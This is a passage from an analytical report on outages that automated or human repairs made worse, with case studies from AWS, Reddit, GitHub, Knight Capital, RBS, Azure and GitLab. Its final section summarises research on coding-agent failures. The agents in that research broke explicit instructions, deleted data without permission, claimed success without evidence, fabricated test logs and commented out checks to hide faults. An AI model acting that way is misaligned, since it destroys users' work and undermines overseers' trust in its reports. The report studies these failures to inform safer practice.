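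The searching also triggered a rare bug that crashed storage machines, and the volumes on those machines then needed new copies too. The crashes left a further 5% of the zone's volumes stuck, while others slowly recovered. To stop the trouble from spreading, the engineers first blocked the creation of new volumes in the zone at 2:40 a.m. At 8:20 a.m. they began cutting the damaged cluster off from the system that controlled storage for the whole region. At 11:30 a.m. they found a way to stop the useless searching without blocking the machines' other communication, and the cluster stopped getting worse.

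Many of the copies that the machines were trying to replace were probably intact. The network had cut them off without damaging them, and it was working again. AWS's remedy supports this view. After a large interruption, machines now wait longer between attempts and concentrate on reconnecting to the old copies. If they had done this in 2011, most of the storm would probably not have happened. By this report's definition, the re-mirroring was a compounding repair.

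Another precaution slowed the recovery but was worth keeping. EBS does not reuse a failed machine until it has safely copied all the data on it, so AWS had to get more space by physically moving servers from elsewhere in the region. It began adding substantial capacity at about 2 a.m. the next day. Engineers had also backed up many stuck volumes early on, and they later used these backups to restore most of the volumes that the new space had not recovered. AWS could not restore 0.07% of the zone's volumes in a consistent state. The last volumes it worked on had suffered machine failures. The storm was causing such failures, but AWS does not estimate how many of these volumes would have survived without the storm.

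### Reddit, August 2016: a third of the servers

Reddit's autoscaler added servers when traffic rose, removed them when it fell, and replaced any that died. Each server registered in a shared directory to show that it was running, and the autoscaler treated any unregistered server as dead.

On 11 August 2016, Reddit's engineers were moving this directory to new machines. They had first switched off the autoscaler so that it could not interfere, as Williams, Reddit's head of infrastructure development, explains in the talk *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*. They were about a third of the way through pointing the servers at the new directory when Puppet, a tool that regularly returns machines to their prescribed settings, restarted the autoscaler. The autoscaler was still reading the old directory, which did not list the servers that had moved, so it terminated them. According to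 Reddit's post-mortem, quoted in *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*, this took 16 seconds.

Puppet and the autoscaler both worked as designed. Puppet restarted a stopped service, and the autoscaler removed servers that appeared dead. The engineers knew why the service had stopped and why the servers seemed to be missing, but they hadn't recorded this anywhere that either program would check. Williams later suggested adding a command at the top of the autoscaler's script to make it exit immediately, so that a restart would have done nothing.

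The autoscaler could easily start new application servers, but it had also terminated cache servers, which keep frequently requested data in memory to reduce the load on the databases. Their replacements started empty, and the databases could not handle the extra requests. Reddit was down for about an hour and a half and slow for another hour and a half. Nothing had been failing beforehand, so this was an incident caused by maintenance, like the deletion at PocketOS, rather than a repair that made an existing problem worse.

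Williams also describes a case from early 2016, when a discussion of a major news event had grown so long that it was already slowing the processing of comments across Reddit. Engineers gave it a separate queue, but newer comments then got ahead of the older ones they were replying to. The site's self-healing software detected the gaps and repeatedly queued requests to rebuild the discussion, until they filled the memory of the system that handled all of Reddit's queues and caused a site-wide failure. The engineers had to restart that system and lose everything waiting in it.

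### GitHub, October 2018: 43 seconds and a day

At 22:52 UTC on 21 October 2018, workers replacing faulty optical equipment cut the connection between GitHub's East Coast network hub and its main East Coast data centre. The connection was back in 43 seconds, but GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) reports that service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes as a result.

Each of GitHub's databases had one primary server, which accepted changes, and many replicas, which copied them. A program called Orchestrator ran in several places and could promote a replica if a primary failed. During the break, the copies of Orchestrator on the West Coast and in a public cloud could still reach each other. They formed a majority and began promoting West Coast servers to primaries. When the connection returned, GitHub's applications began sending their changes to the West Coast.

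But the East Coast servers had accepted a few seconds of changes that had never reached the West. One of the busiest databases had 954 such changes. Each coast now had changes that the other lacked, so GitHub could not safely switch back.

Reddit lost new posts in 2011 after its engineers overlooked such a split. Williams explains that a bug sometimes made Reddit's software write new posts to a replica when the primary seemed to be down. Engineers saw that the replica no longer matched the primary, so they took it out of use and rebuilt it. This was the normal repair for a faulty replica, but it erased the only copy of those posts.

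By 23:13 UTC, when GitHub called in more database engineers, the West Coast databases had taken in nearly 40 minutes of changes. Switching straight back to the East would have made the site fast again but put those changes at risk. GitHub chose to "prioritize data integrity over site usability and time to recovery", so it kept the West Coast data and set out to rebuild the East from backups. Until the rebuild was done, applications in the East had to send their changes across the country, and the delay made the site unusable for many people. GitHub also paused webhooks, the automatic messages it sends to other programs, and stopped building the websites it hosts.

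GitHub accepted a temporarily slow site to avoid a possibly permanent loss of data, since it could not recreate a comment that a user had written once and forgotten. It could perhaps have saved the West Coast changes in a log, switched back, and merged them later, as it already had to do with the few seconds of East Coast changes. But people had been building on the West Coast data for 40 minutes, so there would have been far more changes to merge and many more conflicts. A service whose data quickly lose their value, such as one that shows live scores, might reasonably make the opposite choice.

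Rebuilding took so long because the backups were several terabytes and stored remotely. All the primaries were back in the East by 11:12 UTC, but many replicas were hours behind, so users saw old or new data depending on which server answered. GitHub had estimated recovery would take two more hours, assuming the replicas would catch up at a steady rate. But as people in Europe and the United States started work, the replicas fell further behind, until GitHub added more to share the load. The databases were in order by 16:24 UTC. GitHub still had to process more than five million webhooks and 80,000 website builds, which it finished at 23:03 UTC.

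GitHub had a similar incident in September 2012, when a routine change to its main database created so much load that a health check failed. The software moved the work to a second server, whose memory did not yet hold the commonly used data (GitHub, 2012). That server performed even worse and failed its own check, so the software moved the work back. An engineer then switched off the automation. Turning it on again the next day caused a crash that led to an out-of-date server taking charge, and for seven minutes outsiders could see 16 private code repositories. GitHub wrote that any of its operators would have answered "a resounding no" if asked whether to fail over. It changed the settings so that only a person could start a failover of that database.

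Six years later, Orchestrator was failing over databases automatically again. GitHub's 2018 analysis does not explain why the company had gone back to this, but a company with many databases and far more users has good reason not to wait for a person each time a server fails. GitHub kept automatic failover and planned to stop Orchestrator from promoting a primary in another region. That is a better rule than the one from 2012, since failover within a region had generally been safe. People can also cause the same kind of split. In a later outage, engineers manually redirected traffic from a crashed server that had already accepted about six seconds of changes. For about five hours, new data may have been delayed in becoming visible (GitHub, 2020).

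### A rule for one machine, applied to many

In each of these incidents, something that many machines shared had gone wrong, and the automation treated the result as many separate failures. Each repair would have been right if a single machine, or in GitHub's case a whole data centre, had really failed.

| Outage | What the software detected | What it did | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS load balancers, 2025 | Failed health checks | Took machines and zones out of service | Network configuration arrived late |
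| AWS storage, 2011 | No contact with another copy | Looked for space for a new copy | A network change had cut the machines off |
| Reddit, 2016 | Servers missing from a directory | Terminated them | Engineers were moving the directory |
| GitHub, 2018 | Main data centre unreachable | Promoted databases across the country | A connection was down for 43 seconds |

The number of apparent failures matters because it can indicate a common cause. Suppose that a service has 100 machines, that each has a 1% chance of being broken at any moment, and that they break independently. Usually no more than two will be broken at once, and the chance that 30 or more will be is less than one in 10³⁴. So if 30 fail their health checks together, they almost certainly have a common cause, even if common causes are very rare. A rule that considers each machine separately ignores how many others have failed,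 so it gives the same answer for all 30.

The common cause may be real. In October 2026 a Google data centre lost power, which put the servers in one zone out of action, and Google's systems moved their work to neighbouring zones. *Incidents in the news*, from the software-failure blog Surfing Complexity, describes how the extra load overloaded those zones and caused errors there. If four zones are each 70% full and one fails, the other three have to run at 93% of capacity. If a second then fails, the load on the last two would be 140% of their capacity.

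Automatic recovery worsened an outage of Microsoft's email service on 12 November 2026. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a hidden software defect that made gateway servers unresponsive under heavy load. The service automatically redistributed the failed servers' traffic, which raised the load on the rest and made them more likely to fail from the same defect. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) combines Microsoft's public explanation with traffic measured by internet providers. More than 80% of the servers eventually stopped responding. As they came back, Outlook programs and phones that had been retrying immediately overloaded them, with connection attempts up to 68% above the usual level. Microsoft acknowledged that its automatic recovery was not designed for a failure this broad.

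A second check helps less when it relies on the same logic and information as the first. Google's data centre had two controllers that could start its emergency generators if both mains supplies failed. One supply had failed, and engineers had disconnected the other for maintenance. The disconnected cable still carried voltage, so both controllers, which used identical logic, treated it as a working supply and left the generators off. Having three Enactors did not protect AWS either once the state of the whole system was inconsistent. The same weakness would probably affect a repair agent whose plan is reviewed by another copy of the same model using the same dashboard. A reviewer with a separate source of information, such as customer reports or the maintenance schedule, would be more useful.

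An AI agent that could read the migration plan might connect the missing servers with the migration. The autoscaler followed a fixed rule, so it could not account for the migration unless someone had written that exception in advance. These outages provide no evidence of how often an agent would make the connection.

### Limits on how much automation may remove

After these outages, the companies kept most of their automatic repair but restricted it. In 2011, AWS added spare storage capacity and changed how machines search for space. In 2025, it switched off the DNS Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix them. It also announced that it would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. It planned to restrict incoming work based on queue length and to test the lease system's recovery at scale. Reddit's next autoscaler was designed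 not to act on large numbers of servers at once.

According to an earlier AWS post-mortem, quoted by the training company Educative, AWS slowed down a tool for removing capacity and prevented it from taking any subsystem below the minimum capacity that subsystem needed.

A speed limit gives people time to intervene, while a minimum capacity works however long they take to respond. If automation could remove at most 10% of a fleet every ten minutes, Reddit's autoscaler could have terminated only a tenth of the servers in its 16 seconds, instead of a third, and someone would have had time to stop it. The same limit would have done little for AWS in 2025. Engineers took two hours and 44 minutes from the first detection of the load-balancer problem to switch off failover, and at that rate software can remove an entire fleet in less than two hours.

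A minimum also does harm when the failures are real. If 30 of the 100 machines in the earlier example are truly broken and at least 80 must stay in service, the software can remove only 20. Ten broken machines keep receiving traffic, and about one request in eight fails until somebody steps in, but the service as a whole survives. If the 30 machines are actually healthy, the rule keeps ten of them in service. In either case, reaching the limit is a good time for the software to stop and escalate, because the failure is not an ordinary one.

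People also need a way to overrule the automation. AWS's engineers could turn off failover. Google's engineers tried to switch their data centre to its generators through the controllers, but the controllers blocked the switch because they still detected voltage on the disconnected cable. The engineers had to bring in power from a standby supplier instead, 54 minutes after the outage began.

Limits are also automation and can fail in the same way. On 13 September 2026 a cleanup job overloaded a shared GitHub database. A safeguard was supposed to slow the job down if the database was struggling, but it measured only how far the replicas were behind, and they kept up well while the primary ran out of connections. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* argues that every such safeguard removes a known kind of failure but introduces rarer ones that may be worse. It does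 not oppose AWS's new limit, but argues that companies should also invest in manual controls and in engineers who know when to use them.

This objection is strongest against elaborate safeguards. A fixed cap on how many machines software may terminate is easy to understand and does not depend on a correct diagnosis, so it is unlikely to cause many unexpected problems. The GitHub safeguard, by contrast, needed a good measure of the database's health, which it lacked.

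Surfing Complexity goes further and conjectures that once a system is fairly reliable, most of its major incidents will involve either an attempt to fix something minor or the unexpected behaviour of a part meant to improve reliability. The outages here fit the conjecture, but many others would too, because large systems contain a lot of reliability software that is involved in almost everything. The blog counts Google's power failure as a minor fix gone wrong, but concedes that the maintenance doesn't quite fit that description.

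### What the owners do not tell

A company that writes its own post-mortem knows more about the outage than anyone else, but it also decides what to include. In its 2025 summary, AWS says its engineers attempted "multiple mitigation steps" on the lease system between 2:25 and 4:14 a.m., but does not name them. This is the summary's most important omission, because nobody outside the company can tell whether one of those steps made the queue longer, which would make it a compounding repair by people during the outage. AWS also does not give the number of load balancers affected or the amount of capacity that failover removed.

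AWS promises to publish a summary only after an event with broad and significant impact. The summary is to cover the event's scope, the contributing factors and the actions taken in response, but AWS does not promise to describe repairs that its engineers tried and abandoned. Its public list contains 18 summaries from April 2011 to October 2025. Like the case reports about AI agents, the list leaves out the repairs that worked, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from it.

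Some post-mortems identify mistakes without explaining why they happened. In another recent outage, a Google technician unplugged all the fibres on a set of routers within 13 minutes. In its report, Google blamed the instructions, which did not specify working on one router at a time, and the technician, who saw light in a cable but did not stop. Surfing Complexity criticises the report for not explaining how the faulty instructions came about or why the technician carried on. Without those explanations, it is hard to know whether the training Google prescribed would help.

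A company may also reach a reassuring conclusion before it finishes the work. In 2018, GitHub wrote that no user data had been lost, but it reported in the same paragraph that it was still reconciling a few seconds of changes by hand. Later in the analysis, it mentions dropping about 200,000 webhook messages because they had waited too long. A customer whose software was waiting for one of those messages might count it as user data, even if GitHub does not.

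Secondary accounts can add errors. Williams wrote that about a third of Reddit's servers were terminated, while *Governor*, a section of the book *Release It!*, describes the autoscaler shutting down nearly all of them. Williams's figure is the better one because he was describing his own company's systems and a third matches how far the migration had progressed.

Outside measurements are more useful, although they don't always measure the same thing. According to *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026), the preliminary report on Microsoft's outage put its length at 23 hours and 50 minutes. Redmond's own email was out for nearly 18 hours, and Infoblox's traffic data show almost the same length. Microsoft counts until it considers the service fully recovered, so both figures can be right. The traffic data also show service returning in waves as Microsoft applied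 its fix in stages, but not what its engineers had tried during the night.

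## Rollbacks and emergency fixes that caused a second failure

When AWS engineers reversed their mistaken network change in April 2011, the network recovered but the storage machines did not. Reversing a change may not fully repair a system if other parts of it have changed in the meantime.

The four outages below date from 2012 and 2017. People made the decisive repairs in all four, and no AI agent was involved. In one of them, ordinary software spread the original fault.

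### Why a rollback is not an inverse

A rollback changes only the software, so a version that worked before an upgrade may misread data the upgrade has changed. Suppose a shop's website stores prices in pounds, and a new version stores them in pence. After the upgrade, the database lists a £19.99 jacket as 1999. If the new version has a bug and the shop goes back to the old one, the old program reads that price as £1,999.

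Rolling back an upgrade restores a system's old code, but not its data, the work waiting in its queues, or the condition of the other machines it deals with, all of which change while the new code runs. Restoring all four takes a purpose-built undo mechanism. Time has also passed, so a job due at midnight may be finished, half finished or missed, and the old code may be unable to detect which.

Large systems also have many parts, each with its own version. Three parts with two versions each can form eight combinations, and ten parts can form 1,024. A company will have run the old versions together for months and tested the new ones together before release, but a hurried rollback can produce a mixture that nobody has tried. Engineers also roll back only when something goes wrong, so they usually know less about rolling back than about releasing a new version.

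### Knight Capital: removing the code that worked

In 2012 the brokerage Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had filled the original. The main source on the SMARS failure of 1 August is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

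SMARS, Knight Capital's order router, still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight began installing new code to replace Power Peg and support a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused an order flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers, and nobody noticed that this server still had Power Peg.

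When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders to the exchanges long after it had filled the customer's order. Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from because the account collected them from several sources. Their monitoring tool also fell behind in heavy trading and gave inaccurate figures.

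Knight's staff would also have known that new code had just gone live. In one attempt to stop the problem, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders kept arriving with the flag set, and the flag now started Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC found that this "worsened the problem".

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

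The order does not give the time of the uninstall, so we can't work out from it how much of the loss the repair caused. Suppose each server running Power Peg did damage at the same steady rate, and that Knight would have stopped trading at the same moment without the repair. If staff removed the new code five minutes before trading stopped, the seven extra servers account for 35 of 80 server-minutes of faulty trading, or 44%. If they removed it twenty minutes before, the share is 76%.

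Listing the code version on each of the eight servers would have revealed the missing copy, and sorting the faulty orders by the server that sent them might have done so too. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody used them to diagnose the problem later. A repair agent could have searched them in seconds, but it would still have had to connect a function retired nine years earlier with the faulty orders.

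Knight could also have disconnected SMARS from the market. Knight would have had to turn customers away, but the losses would have stopped growing before anyone found the cause. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect the system.

### RBS: backing out an upgrade that worked with help

Banks update their customers' accounts overnight. A program called a batch scheduler puts the night's jobs, such as recording deposits and processing payrolls, into queues and runs them in the right order. The Royal Bank of Scotland group used one scheduler for NatWest and Ulster Bank and another for RBS itself.

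On Sunday 17 June 2012 the group's technology staff upgraded the NatWest and Ulster Bank scheduler from Version 1 to Version 2A. The *Final Notice* (2014) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes the first full run on Monday evening, when the mainframe was unusually busy, the system slowed down, and several batches failed. In-house experts re-ran the failed batches by hand, and the night's work was complete before morning.

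On Tuesday the staff went back to Version 1. Many jobs then failed to appear in the queues, and the backlog began to grow. Version 2A was a patched Version 2, and the patch made it incompatible with Version 1. The staff had successfully tested going back from Version 2, but they hadn't tested going back from 2A. They had also run their tests without a realistic amount and mix of work in the queues.

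When the staff decided to roll back, they knew that the new scheduler was struggling but could finish a night's work with help. They had also successfully tested what looked like the same rollback. A rehearsal with the exact version and realistic queues would have shown the problem. Even after the rollback, they could probably have done an easier check by comparing the queued jobs with the list of jobs due that night before releasing incomplete batches.

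Staff reloaded the missing jobs by hand. By Wednesday morning they had nearly finished NatWest's batch for Tuesday, but Ulster Bank's was far behind. By Thursday it was more than a day late, and two days' files were in the system at once and interfering with each other. Computerworld's *RBS says UK - not Indian - IT staff caused outage* reports that Stephen Hester, the group's chief executive, told members of parliament that the team could not see which transactions the system had processed before it failed. They had to work this out before going on, to avoid missing payments or processing them twice.

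The outage affected at least 6.5 million customers in the UK, a tenth of the population. Some were stuck abroad without cash, and some businesses could not pay their staff. Most RBS and NatWest systems were working again by 26 June and most of Ulster Bank's by 10 July. In the Republic of Ireland, about 600,000 customers went without basic services over a 28-day period, according to the Central Bank of Ireland, which fined Ulster Bank's Irish company €3.5 million. The FCA fined the British banks £42 million. The Bank of England's *PRA fines Royal Bank of Scotland, Natwest Bank and Ulster Bank* (2014) announced a further £14 million fine from a second British regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority. The group also paid about £70 million to UK customers and about €59 million to customers in Ireland.

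The rollback was very probably a compounding repair. Customers' accounts were up to date on Tuesday morning. Nobody knows how many more nights the experts could have kept the new scheduler going by hand, but several weeks of difficult nights for the staff would have done far less harm than what followed.

The rollback's role is easy to miss in shorter accounts. RBS (2014) told its customers that the cause was "a software upgrade failure", and the Central Bank of Ireland wrote of difficulties with an upgrade. Anyone counting the causes of outages from such summaries would attribute this one to the upgrade and miss the rollback.

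The group had also missed an earlier warning. In August 2010 its internal auditors reviewed how staff backed out scheduler changes. The auditors could not fully test the controls because nobody had documented the steps in earlier rollbacks, but they left this out of their final report.

RBS has since introduced separate overnight systems for each bank. This should keep a failure at one bank from reaching the others, and lets staff try a rollback on a smaller system.

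### Azure: a correct diagnosis and a bad package

Microsoft's cloud platform, then called Windows Azure, failed twice on the night of 28 February 2012. Automatic repair spread the first failure, and engineers caused the second while fixing the first.

Azure ran customers' virtual machines on physical servers grouped in clusters of about 1,000. Each virtual machine contained a guest agent, a small conventional program that reported to a host agent on the physical server. When a new virtual machine started, its guest agent created a security certificate valid for one year. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* (2012) explains that the guest agent calculated the expiry date by adding one to the year. From midnight UTC on 29 February 2012 (4 p.m. on 28 February in Seattle), the result was 29 February 2013, a date that does not exist. The guest agent could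 not create the certificate, so it shut down.

When the host agent had not heard from the guest agent after 25 minutes, it restarted the virtual machine and waited again. After three failures, it reported that the server's hardware was faulty, and the cluster's control software moved all of the server's virtual machines to other servers, a process Microsoft called "service healing". But each move started a new guest agent, which calculated the same impossible date and made the next server look faulty too.

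A limit kept this from spreading to every server in a cluster. Once enough servers appeared faulty, the control software stopped trying to repair them and left the problem to people. The first clusters reached the limit at 5:15 p.m., and developers had found the bug by 6:38 p.m. They corrected the guest agent, tested it, installed it in one live cluster, and began sending it to the rest at 2:11 a.m.

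Seven clusters needed a different fix because they had only just begun an unrelated upgrade when the bug appeared, so most of their servers still had the older host agent. The engineers decided to install that older agent on every server in these clusters, together with the corrected guest agent. They tried this on one server, where the virtual machines started and seemed healthy.

An update normally took many hours because Azure changed each customer's machines in groups so that some were always running. The engineers trusted their test enough to choose what Microsoft calls a "blast" update, which changed every server at once. They sent it out at 2:47 a.m. The package combined the older host agent with incompatible networking software written for the newer one. Every virtual machine in the seven clusters lost its network connection, including those that had been working. Other Azure services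 ran in these clusters, so applications elsewhere also failed.

The engineers had diagnosed the problem correctly, and their fix to the guest agent was sound, but the package also contained a mismatched part. They missed it because they had tested whether the virtual machines started, but not whether anyone could reach them. Connecting to one virtual machine on the test server would have revealed the mistake. They ran this check on a corrected package at 3:40 a.m., less than an hour after the first blast. They then installed the package with a second blast, and the clusters were mostly working by 8 a.m. But the repeated changes had corrupted some servers, and staff spent the rest of the day restoring them by hand.

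The blast would save time only if the package worked. It cut off seven clusters for about five hours. A slower update would have prolonged a partial outage, in which most customers with several virtual machines still had service at reduced capacity, but it would have disconnected only the first group of machines before someone could notice the problem.

### GitLab: the right command on the wrong server

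In January 2017, GitLab.com, which hosts software projects, kept its production database on one server, db1, and a continuously updated copy on another, db2. On the evening of 31 January, a surge in load made db2 fall behind. Before db2 could copy some records of recent changes, db1 deleted them, so db2 could not catch up. The usual repair is to delete the data on db2 and copy everything again from db1.

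GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes an engineer doing this, which left db1 with the only current copy. The copying program then hung without explanation. The engineers raised a limit on connections, lowered another setting to get the database to restart, and traced the program, but none of this helped. The program was silently waiting for db1 to start sending data, which is normal. A colleague who was not there that evening knew this, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's documentation made it clear.

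At about 11:30 p.m. an engineer suspected that the failed attempts had left files on db2 that were in the way, and deleted the database directory again, but this time on db1. The engineer noticed the mistake and stopped the command after a second or two, but by then only about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes remained, according to an earlier account by GitLab (2017).

GitLab then looked for its backups. A nightly job should have sent a copy to Amazon's cloud, but the storage there was empty. The job had been using the wrong version of the backup program, which stopped with an error each time. The job emailed warnings, but the receiving mail server rejected them. GitLab had not switched on its cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers because it assumed the other backups were enough. A daily snapshot for the test environment was almost 24 hours old.

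The best remaining copy was about six hours old and existed only because the engineer who later deleted the data had made it that afternoon for an unrelated test. Copying it back from slow disks took around 18 hours. GitLab lost everything written to the database after 5:20 p.m., including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

The restore did not return the system to its old state either. GitLab had already assigned ID numbers to records that no longer existed, so it moved every counter forward by 100,000 to avoid reusing those numbers.

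Checking the server's name would have revealed the mistake, and GitLab planned to make the names more prominent on engineers' screens. But an engineer who is sure of being on db2 may not look. Renaming a directory before deleting it is safer. On db1, this would still have interrupted the live database, but the data would have stayed on the disk. An AI agent made a similar mistake at DataTalks.Club when it ran a reasonable cleanup command on the wrong state file, so agents also need a step that is easy to reverse.

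GitLab could also have waited. The database was still running on db1, and the colleague who understood the silent program might have finished the job in the morning. EnterpriseDB's *Dataloss at GitLab* (2017), written by a database specialist the next day, points out that a delay of 4 gigabytes between two servers is sometimes normal, but here db2 could no longer catch up by itself. A night without a second server would have seemed acceptable to engineers who believed they had good backups. The risk was greater than they knew, because if db1 had failed before morning, GitLab would have been left with the same outdated snapshots.

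### Judging a repair after the outcome is known

These checks are easy to name now. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review of the research, notes that in many countries the law allows defendants to be judged only on what they could reasonably have known at the time.

John Allspaw, an engineer who writes about learning from outages, defends Knight's staff in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013). He argues that the SEC wrote its order to establish which rules Knight had broken, and that it does not explain why the staff acted as they did. The order omits what they could see, why a rollback looked promising, and whether they discussed it first. He finds it unsurprising that engineers would respond to a problem after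 a release by going back to the last working version. Readers who think Knight was reckless might consider whether they would still think so if the same decisions had cost $1,000.

One reader replied that the SEC had told brokers in 2010 to install automatic limits at exactly this point. Allspaw answered that the rule required only "appropriate" limits, and that ten trading firms would define that word in ten different ways. Although this is a fair point about rules in general, it does little to excuse Knight. Knight had already set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were piling up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the trading.

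Stopping can also attract blame. Allspaw (2019) recalls that critics attacked Knight for failing to halt at once. In July 2015 the New York Stock Exchange halted trading for several hours after finding a fault, and a newspaper column called the exchange bumbling and the halt unnecessary. Someone who stops early can seldom prove what would have happened otherwise, so an organisation that wants people or agents to stop has to avoid punishing them when the danger turns out to be small.

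Richard Cook, a healthcare safety researcher, commented under Allspaw's 2013 post that people in laboratory studies still show hindsight bias after being warned about it. The bias can also affect which remedy people choose. Morris, Moore and Sim, in *Choosing remedies after accidents*, found that people who had come up with an "if only" thought about an accident often went on to choose remedies aimed at human error. Someone who thinks "if only the engineer had checked the server's name" would naturally propose a clearer screen. GitLab instead put most of its effort into hourly snapshots, automatic backup tests, and making someone responsible for the backups. These measures would also help after a disk failure, which can happen without any human error.

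It is fairer to ask whether a check was worth making with the time and information people had, before they knew which part would fail. Testing the network at Azure was clearly worth making time for, because a virtual machine that nobody can reach is useless and the test takes minutes. Rehearsing the exact rollback at RBS was also worthwhile, because customers were not yet suffering and the experts had just got through a night's work by hand. The FCA similarly blamed the bank's preparation and called its handling of the outage satisfactory.

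Knight's staff had the least time and the worst information. Comparing the servers would have been sensible, but it was one of many checks they could have made while the losses grew. Their repair was therefore one of the easier decisions to defend, even though it was the most expensive. Leaving SMARS connected to the market while they looked for the cause is harder to defend.

### Why rollback is still usually the first repair to try

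A rollback doesn't require a diagnosis. If a service breaks minutes after a release, the release is the most likely cause, and rolling it back removes the bug. The old version has also handled real customers for weeks or months, whereas an emergency patch may be an hour old. Engineers can also prepare and practise a rollback before anything goes wrong, which they can't do for most repairs.

Always rolling back can be a very good policy even if a few rollbacks go terribly wrong. Suppose a company has 100 bad releases, and each would cause a two-hour outage if engineers fixed the bug instead of rolling back. If rolling back ends 95 of these outages in ten minutes but stretches the other five to seven hours, it reduces the total from 200 hours to about 51. Yet people would write only about the five that went wrong, so estimating the real proportions requires counting outcomes across many incidents.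 The average is also a poor guide when a single failure could ruin the company, as at Knight, so the size of the possible loss matters as well as its probability.

A rollback can be risky because the new version may have written data or queued work that the old one cannot read, the servers may be running different versions, or nobody may have tested rolling back from the exact version in use. Teams can check for all of these problems before a release, when there is no hurry. GitLab, for instance, was building a tool that let developers apply and reverse database changes in a test environment.

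It also helps to check which complete configuration works now, because it may not be the oldest one. At Knight it was the new code on seven of the eight servers. At Azure most clusters had the newer host agent or were close to having it, and the corrected guest agent worked there. In both cases the repair moved machines away from a working configuration. Knight's staff did not know this, but Microsoft's engineers knew the state of their clusters and could have finished the upgrade in the remaining seven clusters.

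Trying a rollback on one machine first limits the harm if the rollback is a mistake. If Knight had removed the new code from a single server, it would have added one faulty server instead of seven. But a trial only helps if someone can see the result. Knight's tools showed positions by account and lagged behind the market, so the staff might not have noticed the damage. Azure's engineers did start with one server, but they measured the wrong thing.

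A repair agent could do much of this checking faster than people. Comparing the code on eight servers takes seconds, and an agent can try to connect to a virtual machine right after changing it. It would have had less of an advantage at RBS, where the records contained a successful rollback test and only a single letter in a version number indicated that the test did not apply.

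## What counts across many incidents show

A single outage can't show whether rollbacks and other repairs usually help. It is better to collect many incidents by a fixed rule and classify them all in the same way. Researchers have done this with public post-mortems, Microsoft's internal records and complaints about coding agents. Nobody has yet counted repairs that made the damage worse. The closest existing counts are of repairs that failed and automation that got in the way.

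### Automation in public incident reports

The VOID is a database of more than 10,000 reports about software incidents. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024), who heads the VOID, searched it for terms such as "automated", "load balancer", "self-heal" and "retry storm", and kept 189 of the 459 reports found. Each was coded for whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped to solve it, and whether people had to step in. They did in 75% of the 189 incidents.

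This doesn't mean that automatic repair fails three times out of four. When automation ends a fault in seconds, the company has little reason to publish a report, so the database probably contains few such successes. Some of the search terms also favour bad outcomes. A report that mentions a "retry storm", in which programs overload a service by repeating their failed requests, probably describes automation doing harm. In some of the 142 incidents, the automation may have done nothing wrong but been unable to finish the job.

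Nash's most relevant category is automation that hinders repair. Google's generator controllers would fit it, because they blocked engineers trying to restore power. Nash concludes that automation can unexpectedly make an incident worse, but the 75% figure doesn't measure how often that happens.

Nash connects the need for people to Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. Bainbridge argued that fixing a system is likely to take more knowledge than running it normally. If an agent handles all the ordinary incidents, engineers will get only the hard ones and will have had less practice.

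### 547 failures of coding agents

Al Hasan and Biswas, who collected several of the cases described earlier, began with 16,586 issues from the public pages of 13 AI coding tools and models. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, leaving 789. The lead researcher and two annotators read those and confirmed 547. On two test batches of 30 and 39 issues, the annotators' agreement with the lead researcher was 0.93 and 1.00 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

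Of the 547 failures, 150 were rated critical and 176 high, so 326, or nearly 60%, were in the top two levels. More than 65% of the failures happened while an agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. In 221 cases the agent broke an explicit instruction, and in 134 it destroyed data, code or system files without permission. One issue could count under several headings.

In a smaller group of 13 "evasive repairs", the agent removed the sign of a fault but left the fault in place. One agent, for example, got rid of an error by commenting out the code that checked the data. A repair loop that checks only whether the alert has cleared would count this as a success.

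Al Hasan and Biswas found that agents that ran into difficulty often made changes without permission or claimed success when they should have stopped. During bug fixing, they counted 155 instances of unauthorised changes, 76 of deception (by which they mean a claim without evidence) and 60 of fabrication, such as a fake test log. These are not counts of separate failures. Under the paper's other coding, fabrication appears in only 53 issues in the whole dataset, so either one issue can include several instances or the word means different things in the two codings.

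The paper's conclusion that agents "rarely fail safely" is too strong. If an agent stops and asks for help, its user has no safety failure to report, so even if agents halted properly 99 times out of 100, the dataset would contain only the hundredth case. The dataset shows what agents do when they fail badly, but not how often they stop.

For the same reason, the 65% is a share of reported failures, not a failure rate. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge they can't estimate the chance of failure per task. Bug fixing and setup may be especially dangerous, or people may simply use agents for them a lot.

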